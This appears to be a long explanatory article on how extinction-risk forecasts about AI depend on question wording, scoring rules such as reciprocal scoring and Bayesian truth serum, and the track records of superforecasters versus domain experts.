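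Whether people answer in percentages or odds may also matter. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that people usually see percentages in questions such as who will win an election, where most answers lie between 5% and 95%, and see odds in connection with lotteries. To this commenter, 0.1% sounded low and one in a thousand sounded high, though they are equal. Someone who wants to sound dismissive might therefore answer 0.1% when asked for a percentage but one in a million when asked for odds. Another commenter thought the examples were the more likely cause and proposed a test that would give one group examples of rare events written as percentages and another group examples of common events written as odds.

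The lower answers may not be the more accurate ones. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, then heard the figure for lightning and changed the guess to one in 70,000. The right answer is about one in 50,000. The example raised the estimate and made it much more accurate, but lightning is also a cause of death with a known rate, so Rodriguez could reason about which was more common. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. If so, people can learn what one in a million means from a list of examples, but the list won't help them decide whether the risk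 from AI is that low.

### Wording experiments on AI researchers

The 2023 AI Impacts survey tested wording on people who work with numbers. It randomly assigned its respondents to one of three questions about extinction, and also asked nearly all of them to divide 100% among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results:

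| Event to estimate | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

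Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the researchers whose question mentioned losing control gave a median probability twice as high. The doubling exaggerates the difference, because so many people answer 5% or 10% that the median tends to jump from one to the other. The mean was only a fifth higher, but with samples this large, that difference of three percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

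Wording had a bigger effect on dates. Half of the respondents said how many years it would take for AI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of outperforming people at every task, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 17 years. The other half gave the probability of this happening within fixed numbers of years, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 34 years. AI Impacts does not know which format is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight. This removes the bias only if the errors from the two formats are similar in size and opposite in direction.

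The survey also asked some researchers when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close, and the date for occupations should if anything be earlier. Part of the 69-year gap may have causes other than the change from "task" to "occupation". Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and those asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Some may also have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the question asked only when it would be feasible.

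### Why small probabilities are hard to state

*Anchoring* is people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen, even when it carries little information. The public's examples may have anchored their answers, and the list of earlier estimates that FRI gave the XPT's participants may have done the same. An empty percentage box can also suggest a scale. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI causing human extinction and then put the probability at about 15%.

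The ends of the probability scale also distort estimates. Someone who believes a risk is 0.05% and misjudges by half a percentage point can report 0.55% but not minus 0.45%, so errors near zero push the average up. Han and Budescu describe this effect in their review of earlier research, along with a general tendency to overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1.

Rounding can also distort estimates of small risks. Suppose 100 people all put a risk at 0.05%, but the form accepts only whole percentages. The nearest is 0%, which would mean the event is impossible, so some choose 1%, twenty times what they believe. If 40 of them do, the mean is 0.4% and the median is 0%. If 51 do, the median is 1%. Two groups with identical beliefs could report medians of 0% and 1% because one is slightly more reluctant to write zero. The XPT accepted decimals, but a participant who thinks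 only in whole percentages makes the same error even when decimals are allowed.

Precision makes forecasts more accurate, at least for practised forecasters. The Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* reports that the Good Judgment Project's forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them to broad categories like those of US intelligence analysts, for whom "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy. Jeffrey Friedman, one of the researchers, said that precision helped most with very small probabilities and gave the difference between 5% and 2% as an example that matters for policy. Both of those probabilities are much larger than 0.38% and 0.038%. To check whether anyone can tell the two smaller ones apart, researchers would need about a thousand resolved questions, on which they would expect about four events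 at the higher rate and probably none at the lower.

Asking about a small risk may also raise people's estimates of it. Avital Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with FRI, explains that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. The post cites Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on choices between gambles, which is imperfect evidence here because a person can know the exact odds of a lottery and still pay too much for a ticket. If attention does raise estimates, people who think about extinction for a living may be affected most, though the superforecasters in the XPT also spent months on the subject without giving high figures.

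Finally, the probability people give an event depends on how much detail they see. *Unpacking* an event means listing the ways it could happen. "Extinction caused by AI" becomes extinction through an engineered pathogen, a war that AI starts, a takeover by AI, or some other route. The total usually rises, because the list brings to mind possibilities that people had overlooked or barely considered. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, treats a stated probability as a balance between the support that comes to mind for an event and for its alternative:

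P(extinction) = support for extinction / (support for extinction + support for survival)

Suppose a person's support is 3 for extinction and 97 for survival, which gives an answer of 3%. If a list of routes to extinction doubles the support for extinction, the answer rises to 5.8%. If a list of ways to survive doubles the support for survival instead, the answer falls to 1.5%. In both cases the answer changes even though the person has learned nothing new about AI.

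This could explain why AI researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a mean of only 9% when they had to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes. The event was broader than extinction, and the question assumed very capable AI, so the figure should have been higher than the 16% given in answer to the direct question. The XPT results don't support an unpacking effect, because superforecasters' medians for the named causes of extinction added up to less than their median for extinction from any cause. Unpacking should have made the sum larger, although medians need not add up to the median for the total. Splitting an event into *steps* that must all happen can lower the estimate, because multiplying several probabilities soon gives a small number. A commenter on the post by Morris expected extinction forecasts to fall considerably if FRI split the questions up in that way.

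### Whether experts and superforecasters are less susceptible

Wording affected the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, but their median probabilities of extinction differed only by a factor of two, compared with 600,000 for the public. The comparison is biased in the researchers' favour, since AI Impacts always asked them for percentages and never gave them examples of rare events. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that wording might affect its respondents to some degree. But it infers that examples would be unlikely to lower their answers radically, because those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. This is weak evidence, because worried people think more about the risk, and someone can think for years about how AI might kill everyone without getting any practice at distinguishing a 1% probability from a 0.01% one.

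An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the wording to affect the tournament's participants less than the public, because most experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter agreed but replied that even an effect much smaller than a factor of nearly a million could matter. If odds and examples lowered superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and experts' answers ten-thousandfold, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000. The experts would then be slightly less worried than the superforecasters.

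Superforecasters can give very small probabilities. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, while the AI experts' was 0.02%. The experts' median was about 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. The ratio is largest where the probabilities are smallest, as it would be if experts were more reluctant to give probabilities near zero. But experts also expected advanced AI to arrive earlier, which would produce a similar pattern.

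At the time of Karger's 2024 interview, FRI had not yet tried the odds and examples on either group. It had begun a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on events whose probabilities researchers can check. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others, though Karger warned that this might not hold up. FRI also planned to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities, and whether they estimate such probabilities accurately in simulated worlds where the right answer is known. Karger hopes to start with the risk of death by lightning this year, move to the same risk in fifty years, when technology may have changed it, and then work towards questions with no past rate. That last step is the hardest to justify, for the reason that critics of AI forecasts give.

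### Different events with the same name

Even people who are good at estimating small probabilities will appear to disagree if they are forecasting different events. An AI system could permanently take control from humanity and leave everyone alive. A question about extinction excludes that outcome, but the AI Impacts questions were written to include permanent disempowerment, so the 5% from AI Impacts and the 3% from the XPT experts are estimates for different events.

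The word "cause" adds to the confusion because some respondents to FRI's LEAP survey read it broadly and others narrowly. The table shows how much such differences can matter for two imaginary forecasters who hold the same beliefs about what will happen by 2100.

| Possible outcome by 2100 | Probability both give it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone on its own initiative | 0.3% | 0.3% |
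| People deliberately use AI to kill everyone | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Everyone dies in a war to which AI contributed | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| AI causes a permanent collapse, with survivors | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| People permanently lose control to AI but live on | 1.5% | 3.0% |

If one of them takes "AI catastrophe" to mean only the outcome in the top row and the other includes every row, they report 0.3% and 3%, even though they disagree only about what the phrase means.

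FRI's follow-up question asked about extinction if AGI exists by 2070, but it did not specify that AI had to be the cause. The superforecasters' median was 1%, the same as they had given for extinction from *any* cause without assuming AGI, and well above the 0.38% they had given for extinction caused by AI. The AI experts' median was 6%, which is also what experts in general had given for extinction from any cause. Assuming AGI may have made participants more worried, or they may just have been answering a broader question.

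Precise definitions help only if people use them. The XPT defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, which would require the deaths of 99.99994% of people now alive. A commenter on the post by Morris suspected that many forecasters were picturing losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people. The commenter suggested asking about several levels in between.

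### Reading 0.38% against 3%

In the XPT, experts and superforecasters answered the same question, in the same format, with the same list of earlier estimates, so wording can explain the gap between them only if it affected them differently. The one-parameter formula in Han and Budescu, which raises the odds to a power, gives an idea of how large that difference would have to be. A power below 1 pulls a probability towards 50%. If both groups believed the probability was 0.38% and only the experts distorted it, a power of 0.62 would make them report about 3%, and that much distortion is not implausible.

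But the same distortion would have turned a belief of 0.004% about asteroids and other natural hazards into almost 0.2%, and the experts gave 0.004%, the same as the superforecasters. The distortion could still affect forecasts about AI, which has no past rate to look up. Questions with larger probabilities give better evidence of real disagreement. On explosive economic growth, for example, experts gave 25% and superforecasters 2% to 3%. Raising the superforecasters' odds to the power 0.62 would increase their probability only to about 9%.

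If both groups distort small probabilities equally, their beliefs are further apart than their answers. For example, if each group reports its belief raised to the power of 0.62, an eightfold gap between the reports would mean a nearly thirtyfold gap between the beliefs, and both beliefs would be well below the published medians. Which group gives the higher estimate is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap, and the figures themselves are the least reliable. This is a problem for any cost-benefit calculation that uses 0.38% or 3% as the risk.

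FRI could test much of this cheaply by giving a random half of each group odds and examples instead of percentages. If the test had only 29 AI experts, as the XPT did, it would detect a thousandfold drop in their estimates but not a halving.

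## Scoring forecasters by how well they predict each other

Careful wording can help people say what they believe, but it doesn't give them a reason to think hard first. Forecasting tournaments usually use prizes for accuracy to motivate people, but these don't work for extinction. At 5% interest, a $100 prize paid in 78 years is worth about $2 today. Organisers can also score a forecast only if humanity survives. The Brier score, which encourages honest forecasts about elections, would then give a forecast of f a penalty of f², so forecasters would do best by answering zero whatever they believed.

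Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying forecasters to predict one another instead.

### How reciprocal scoring works

The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two teams that cannot communicate. Everyone answers the same question, and each forecaster tries to match the other team's median answer. The larger the squared distance from that median, the smaller the forecaster's prize. If Team B's median for some disaster is 3%, a member of Team A who says 2.5% misses by half a percentage point and one who says 6% misses by three points, so the second squared error is 36 times the first. The organisers can calculate the prizes as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about 2100.

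In 1936, Keynes imagined a newspaper competition that is a precursor to reciprocal scoring. Readers choose the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the winner is whoever comes closest to the average choice. Sensible readers therefore try to guess what the others will guess instead of judging who is prettiest. Reciprocal scoring is meant to avoid this by making forecasters predict the answers of people who are trying to be accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that the most accurate answer then becomes the Schelling point, the answer people settle on when they have to match each other without talking.

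### Honest forecasts and other equilibria

Karger and colleagues analyse the method as a game. A set of forecasts is an *equilibrium* if nobody can win more by changing only their own. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win only if all three give the same answer. They can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say 500 million, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Unfortunately, the same is true if all three say 100 million or all three say 0.

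The paper removes the lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always does the research, that Bob and Charlie know somebody does, and that everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the research too. But the last assumption is close to assuming a common ground truth. It is reasonable for next month's oil price. It is harder to justify for extinction from AI, since the medians of the XPT's experts and superforecasters still differed eightfold after months of work.

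A second model allows for any number of forecasters. Each one receives an estimate of the truth, θ, with a random error that shrinks as they put in more effort. They care about being right, with weight α, and about the prize for matching the others, with weight π. Their best forecast is

f = (α × own best estimate of θ + π × expected average of the others' forecasts) / (α + π)

If the errors are unbiased and everyone else is honest, both quantities in the numerator's brackets equal the forecaster's own estimate, so the forecaster does best by being honest, and a larger prize encourages more effort. This holds only if α is above zero. If forecasters cared only about the prize, they could all add the same amount to their estimates, and nobody would gain by stopping.

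The formula also applies when everyone's research has the same bias, which matters more for extinction. Suppose the bias makes all the forecasts one percentage point too low, and one forecaster discovers this. Their own estimate rises by a point, but they expect the others to answer as before. If π is nine times α, the best forecast for them to submit rises by only a tenth of a point. So although a larger prize makes people work harder, it also leads those who discover a shared bias to correct for less of it in their forecasts.

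Karger and colleagues expect real forecasters to be tempted to answer dishonestly in several ways. Two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number, so the organisers should keep membership anonymous, use more than two teams, or score people against randomly chosen opponents. Lazy forecasters could pick an obvious round number and hope that others do the same. To discourage this, the organisers can require visible contributions to the discussion and offer separate prizes for good written reasons. The risk of forecasters settling on an obvious number is greater when everyone has already seen one, such as the 5% in the XPT's list of earlier estimates.

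Forecasters might also suspect the other team of bias and adjust their predictions to match that bias. The paper proposes using superforecasters, whose track records give forecasters little reason to expect bias. Finally, someone might ignore useful information because the other team is unlikely to have it. Karger and colleagues imagine an article in an uncommon language that each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and a team that shares its discoveries needs only one person to find it. This reasoning doesn't apply to an AI company employee who has seen an unreleased model, because the other team has almost no chance of learning what the employee knows.

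### A test on questions with answers

To find out whether the method makes forecasts less accurate, Karger and colleagues tested it on questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021, they asked 1,479 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, participants gave a median, the value they thought the result was equally likely to be above or below, and four other percentiles to show their uncertainty. The study excluded 195 people, mostly for failing attention checks, rushing or giving impossible answers.

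The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. Everyone received $5, and five people in each group could win $100. In one group the prizes went to those whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes, in another to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and in the control group to people drawn at random. Seventeen superforecasters also took part and competed on how close their forecasts were to the real outcomes.

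The table shows the median participant's error in each group, so a lower number means a more accurate forecaster. The scale sets the control group's *average* error at 0 and its standard deviation at 1.

| Group | People | Error of central forecasts | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for real accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
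| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the central forecasts, the study's main measure, reciprocal scoring did as well as paying for real accuracy (p = 0.40 for the difference), and both did better than the control group. On all five percentiles, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than paying for accuracy (p = 0.03), with about two-thirds as much improvement over the control group.

The second measure is poor, though, because it adds up the squared distance of every percentile from the outcome, which rewards false certainty. In the paper's example, someone gives percentiles of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 75, for a total of 1,125. Someone who gave 80 degrees for all five would get a better score of 125 with the same central forecast. The group paid for real accuracy did give narrower ranges on some questions. Its typical range for new COVID-19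 cases in India was about 84,000 wide, compared with 132,000 for the group paid to match superforecasters. Its better score may therefore be partly due to greater confidence.

A more serious limitation is that the people paid to match superforecasters were predicting a panel that was competing on real accuracy. Two teams with only each other to predict might behave differently. Every question also came with a link to past data that both groups could use, so a good guess at the superforecasters' answer was nearly the same as a good guess at the truth. Forecasts of extinction have neither a panel competing on real accuracy nor comparable past data.

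### Two teams and thirteen policies

In the other study, from the summer of 2020, two teams did predict each other. Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen people each who had excelled in earlier tournaments, and the final sample had 22 forecasters. Over two weeks, they forecast how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and how that number would change if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Nobody can check most of these forecasts, because the government did not adopt the policies in that form. The forecasters' bonuses depended on the squared distance between their forecasts and the other team's median.

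The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They expected the most from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which would save more than 40,000 lives in 2020 according to the pooled forecast. Later research partly supports the ranking. It also found that banning only large gatherings does relatively little, but several studies found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the best single policy. The comparison is loose because the stay-at-home order they considered was stricter than most real ones in the United States.

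The forecasts of deaths without any new policy could be checked against the actual counts, and they were much too low. The pooled median was about 280,000 for 2020, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 deaths by the end of September. The median forecaster gave only a 5% chance that the year's total would exceed 300,000. The pandemic was one event, so this could have been bad luck, and the same people might have done no better if the researchers had paid them for predicting the actual outcomes. Still, nobody could have spotted the error from the teams' close agreement about policies.

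Afterwards, 19 forecasters answered an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by 15% on average. One reason, given by seven people, was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was objectively inaccurate. One would expect this conformity from the formula. It was fairly mild here, but these forecasters had public data and would learn the year's death toll within months.

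### Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring always rewards the answer the other team gives. Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004, can reward a minority answer. People give their own answer and predict what share of others will give each answer, and answers that turn out to be more common than predicted score higher. A related rule, which Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017, uses the same information to choose the "surprisingly popular" answer for the whole group.

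Suppose 100 people say whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. Sixty say Sydney, and they expect 90% of people to agree with them. Forty say Canberra, but they know Sydney is a common mistake and expect 80% of people to make it.

| Answer | Share who gave it | Average predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 60% | 86% |
| Canberra | 40% | 14% |

A majority vote would choose Sydney. Canberra is surprisingly popular, because 40% is far above the predicted 14%, so the 2017 rule chooses the right answer.

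Bayesian truth serum turns the surprise into a payment. The main part of a person's score is

ln(actual share who gave their answer / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. In this example the people who said Canberra get about 1.11 and those who said Sydney get −0.36. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares, which also favours the people who said Canberra. Prelec showed that if the group is large and its members share a prior, telling the truth is an equilibrium. The reasoning is that people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so those who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do. Karger and colleagues cite experiments in which the method made online survey answers more honest.

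Under reciprocal scoring, someone who knows that Australia's capital is Canberra should still answer Sydney if most of the other team would say Sydney. The method therefore relies on choosing teams that rarely make such mistakes. Bayesian truth serum can use ordinary people, but the surprisingly popular answer is likely to be right only if some of them know the truth and also know that others don't. On extinction, both groups may believe they are the ones who know the truth, since AI experts may think that superforecasters are repeating a common mistake about technology, and superforecasters may think that experts are repeating one about prediction.

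### What the best predictors of others believed

For its long-range questions, the XPT asked participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for predictions of what experts and superforecasters would say. Only the predictions about other people counted towards the reciprocal score, so the published medians of 0.38% and 3% depended more on participants' honesty than on prizes. Astral Codex Ten similarly describes the tournament as mostly asking people with good records for their honest impressions.

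Hadshar reports that in both groups, the people who predicted others best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. The table compares the top fifth of predictors with everyone in their group.

| Median for 2100 | All superforecasters | Top 16 predictors | All AI experts | Top 5 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

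Among these people, most of the disagreement between experts and superforecasters disappears. The experts' median for catastrophe is 1.6 times the superforecasters', down from 5.6 times, and their median for extinction is 2.7 times, down from eight. If skill at predicting people is correlated with skill at predicting events, this is a reason to prefer low estimates. Hadshar mentions evidence that the two skills are correlated for short-range questions but adds that nobody knows whether this extends to long-range ones. A link is plausible because predicting opponents' answers requires understanding their arguments.

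However, the superforecasters' higher reciprocal scores came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. They were no better than experts at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may have already known each other's views. This doesn't explain why the best predictors among the experts also gave low estimates, but there were only five of them, so their median is a single person's estimate.

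The low estimates could also come from how the tournament measured errors. People tend to assume that others think roughly as they do, so participants with low forecasts probably predicted low forecasts from everyone. Suppose the true median is 0.38%, one person predicts 0.038% and another predicts 3.8%. Both are wrong by a factor of ten, but the second person's error is ten times as large in percentage points and a hundred times as large when squared. If the XPT squared the gaps in percentage points, as the 2021 method would, it barely penalised people for expecting forecasts that were much too low. Sceptics would then rank near the top even if they understood other people no better than anyone else did. FRI could check this by re-ranking participants by how many times too high or too low their predictions were.

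Karger and colleagues noted in their 2025 article that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Overestimating others lowers a person's reciprocal score, so this finding helps to produce the pattern in the table and is not separate evidence for low estimates. It is also not necessarily a sign of bias, because someone who finds an argument convincing has some reason to expect that others will too. Bayesian truth serum relies on the same reasoning. This defense is weaker for anyone who still overestimated after reading months of other people's forecasts.

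Results on the questions that have already resolved are another reason not to use reciprocal scores to choose between the groups. If predicting others well were a sign of good judgement about the future, and good judgement led to low estimates of risk, then people who did well on the resolved questions should also have given lower risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute found no such correlation. This doesn't rule the idea out, because two measures can each correlate weakly with a third without correlating with each other. But at present, the pattern in the XPT is better evidence of who could predict other forecasters' answers than of who was right about AI.

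### When both teams are wrong

Suppose the best-supported probability of some catastrophe is 3%, but a shared misconception leads both teams to a median of 0.3%. A forecaster who says 0.3% matches the other team exactly and gets a perfect score. A forecaster who has noticed the misconception and says 3% misses by 2.7 percentage points and loses money. The scores measure how well the teams predict each other, so they don't get worse when both teams are too high or too low by the same amount.

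Using teams with different outlooks helps only a little. If a team of experts has a median of 3% and a team of superforecasters has a median of 0.38%, each expert scores best by saying 0.38% and each superforecaster by saying 3%. The teams would have to swap answers to win, and the scores would still not show which number was more accurate. The 2021 paper acknowledges that its basic design needs a panel whose leanings are hard to guess. For teams with known leanings, it suggests a variant in which forecasters learn to predict each school of thought and then combine what they have learned into their own forecast. Nobody could tell how accurate that forecast was until the outcome was known.

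In their 2022 plan for tournaments on existential risk, Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". They treat reciprocal scores as an imperfect proxy for accuracy, which should be trusted only if it is shown to reduce noise or bias or to help predict real events. They propose "shadowing", in which teams answer a question about the world and also predict the other team's answer to it. When the event resolves, researchers can compare the two. They could repeat this for events one, two and three years away to see how quickly the proxy loses its value.

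They expected predictions made under reciprocal scoring to lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary forecasts, because the prospect of a score within days should make people more careful. This was a conjecture, and the graphs in the plan show guesses rather than data.

Shadowing is a sensible way to test the method over a few years, but the result is hard to extend to 2100. Superforecasters have seen the outcomes of many short-range forecasts, so they have had the chance to correct mistakes they shared. That makes matching another team of superforecasters on next year's events a reasonable substitute for accuracy. They have had no outcomes to help them correct shared mistakes about human extinction.

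## Track records and what they show about rare events

Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts cannot show who is right about extinction, so many people instead trust whoever has predicted other things well. This favours superforecasters only if their record is better than the experts'. It also assumes that people who forecast elections and oil prices more accurately tend to be more accurate about disasters that have never happened.

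### Where the superforecasters' reputation comes from

Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts for about twenty years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The book is famous for the claim, repeated in the Long Now Foundation's summary, that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp".

According to *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), the book found that experts forecasting up to five years ahead in their own fields struggled to beat experts from other fields. They also struggled to beat simple extrapolation from past frequencies on questions such as whether a leader would lose power. But the book did not show that experts were no better than chance, and it had no data on forecasts more than five years ahead.

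The Good Judgment Project then showed that some people forecast much better than others. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that, on more than 400 questions over four years, the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the tournament's official control group, the competing research teams, and a prediction market in which intelligence analysts with access to classified information traded. They also give a rough estimate that superforecasters who want to warn of half the events that happen will raise a false alarm for about 16% of the events that don't, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters.

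### Whether superforecasters beat experts

The generalists' win over the analysts' market reflects both the people and the methods, so it does not show that generalists forecast better than specialists who have had the same help. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers credit the project's success to finding talented people, training them and combining their forecasts well. The analysts combined their views by trading, and their job was analysis rather than winning forecasting contests.

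A fairer test would give both groups the same questions, then compare individuals with individuals and medians with medians. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes a survey of this kind that Rhys conducted in 2023. Superforecasters and academics who study economic development predicted the effects of development programmes after two to nine years. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but the superforecasters were better at giving a range that contained the answer. This skill in judging how unsure to be would help in estimating very small probabilities, if it carries over to them.

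### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Researchers have little evidence about long-range forecasts because, as Open Philanthropy notes, past forecasters were often too imprecise for anyone to judge whether they were right. Tetlock had some forecasts that were precise enough, from the research for his 2005 book. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered similar questions and also estimated the chance that borders would change in each of 40 cases.

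Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear cases and 23% of the border cases changed. The table compares experts, who had worked professionally on the subject, with well-educated non-experts. It also shows the score someone would have received by using the actual frequency of change as the forecast for every case, though nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

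| Average Brier score | Actual frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Errors grew with the length of the forecast on both subjects, about two and a half times as fast for borders. Some of this growth is unrelated to skill, because more changes happen over longer periods, which raises everyone's errors. Comparing forecasters with a benchmark based on the actual frequency of changes removes most of that effect. On borders, both groups' errors were about a third lower than the benchmark's after five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower after 25. The nuclear experts' errors were lower than the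 benchmark's by two-thirds after ten years and by half after 25.

The nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that tested weapons within 25 years, and 9% to the other candidates. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When the experts called a change more likely than not, they were also wrong less often, 23% of the time compared with 45% for non-experts.

This is the best evidence that experts can beat generalists over decades, but it is thin. The only countries that changed status were India, Pakistan and North Korea. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The non-experts were not superforecasters, since Tetlock had not selected them for accuracy. In Lugar's 2005 survey, most of the experts predicted at least two new nuclear powers within ten years, but at most one appeared.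 Tetlock and colleagues themselves say they asked easy questions about a calm period of history.

They suggest that experts did well on nuclear weapons because a few facts are enough to predict a country's behaviour: whether it has an active weapons programme, whether it thinks its survival is at stake, and whether other countries can reassure it or pressure it into stopping. Specialists know to look for these. Nobody has shown that a similar list predicts disasters from AI, so AI experts may be more like the border experts, whose knowledge did not improve their forecasts.

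### The first 38 answers from the XPT

Experts and superforecasters can be compared directly on the 38 XPT questions that had answers by mid-2025, which covered subjects including AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. This difference, about that between the 50th and 57th percentiles, was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, at roughly the third percentile of the tournament's participants.

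The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. This improvement was more than five times the largest accuracy gap between groups, so combining many people's forecasts mattered far more than which kind of forecaster they were.

Even so, individuals did no better than assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue, neither of which requires knowledge of the subject. The median forecasts did slightly better than assuming no change, though the evidence is weak, and no better than assuming the trend would continue. FRI explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The questions about unlikely events may also explain part of the near-tie between experts and superforecasters, because all low forecasts get almost perfect Brier scores when an event doesn't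 happen.

The two groups differed more clearly on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
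| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off on all four results. These results all come from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are not independent. Treating them as independent and multiplying the probabilities in each column would favour the experts by about 65 to one. Counting them as a single surprise of average size favours the experts by a little under three to one. Todd's comparison of more recent forecasts with the following 18 months of progress also found AI experts more accurate than superforecasters, though most members of both groups misjudged how soon AI would match top virologists.

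Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, although they had underestimated it in AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Experts expected faster technical change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about the technology they study.

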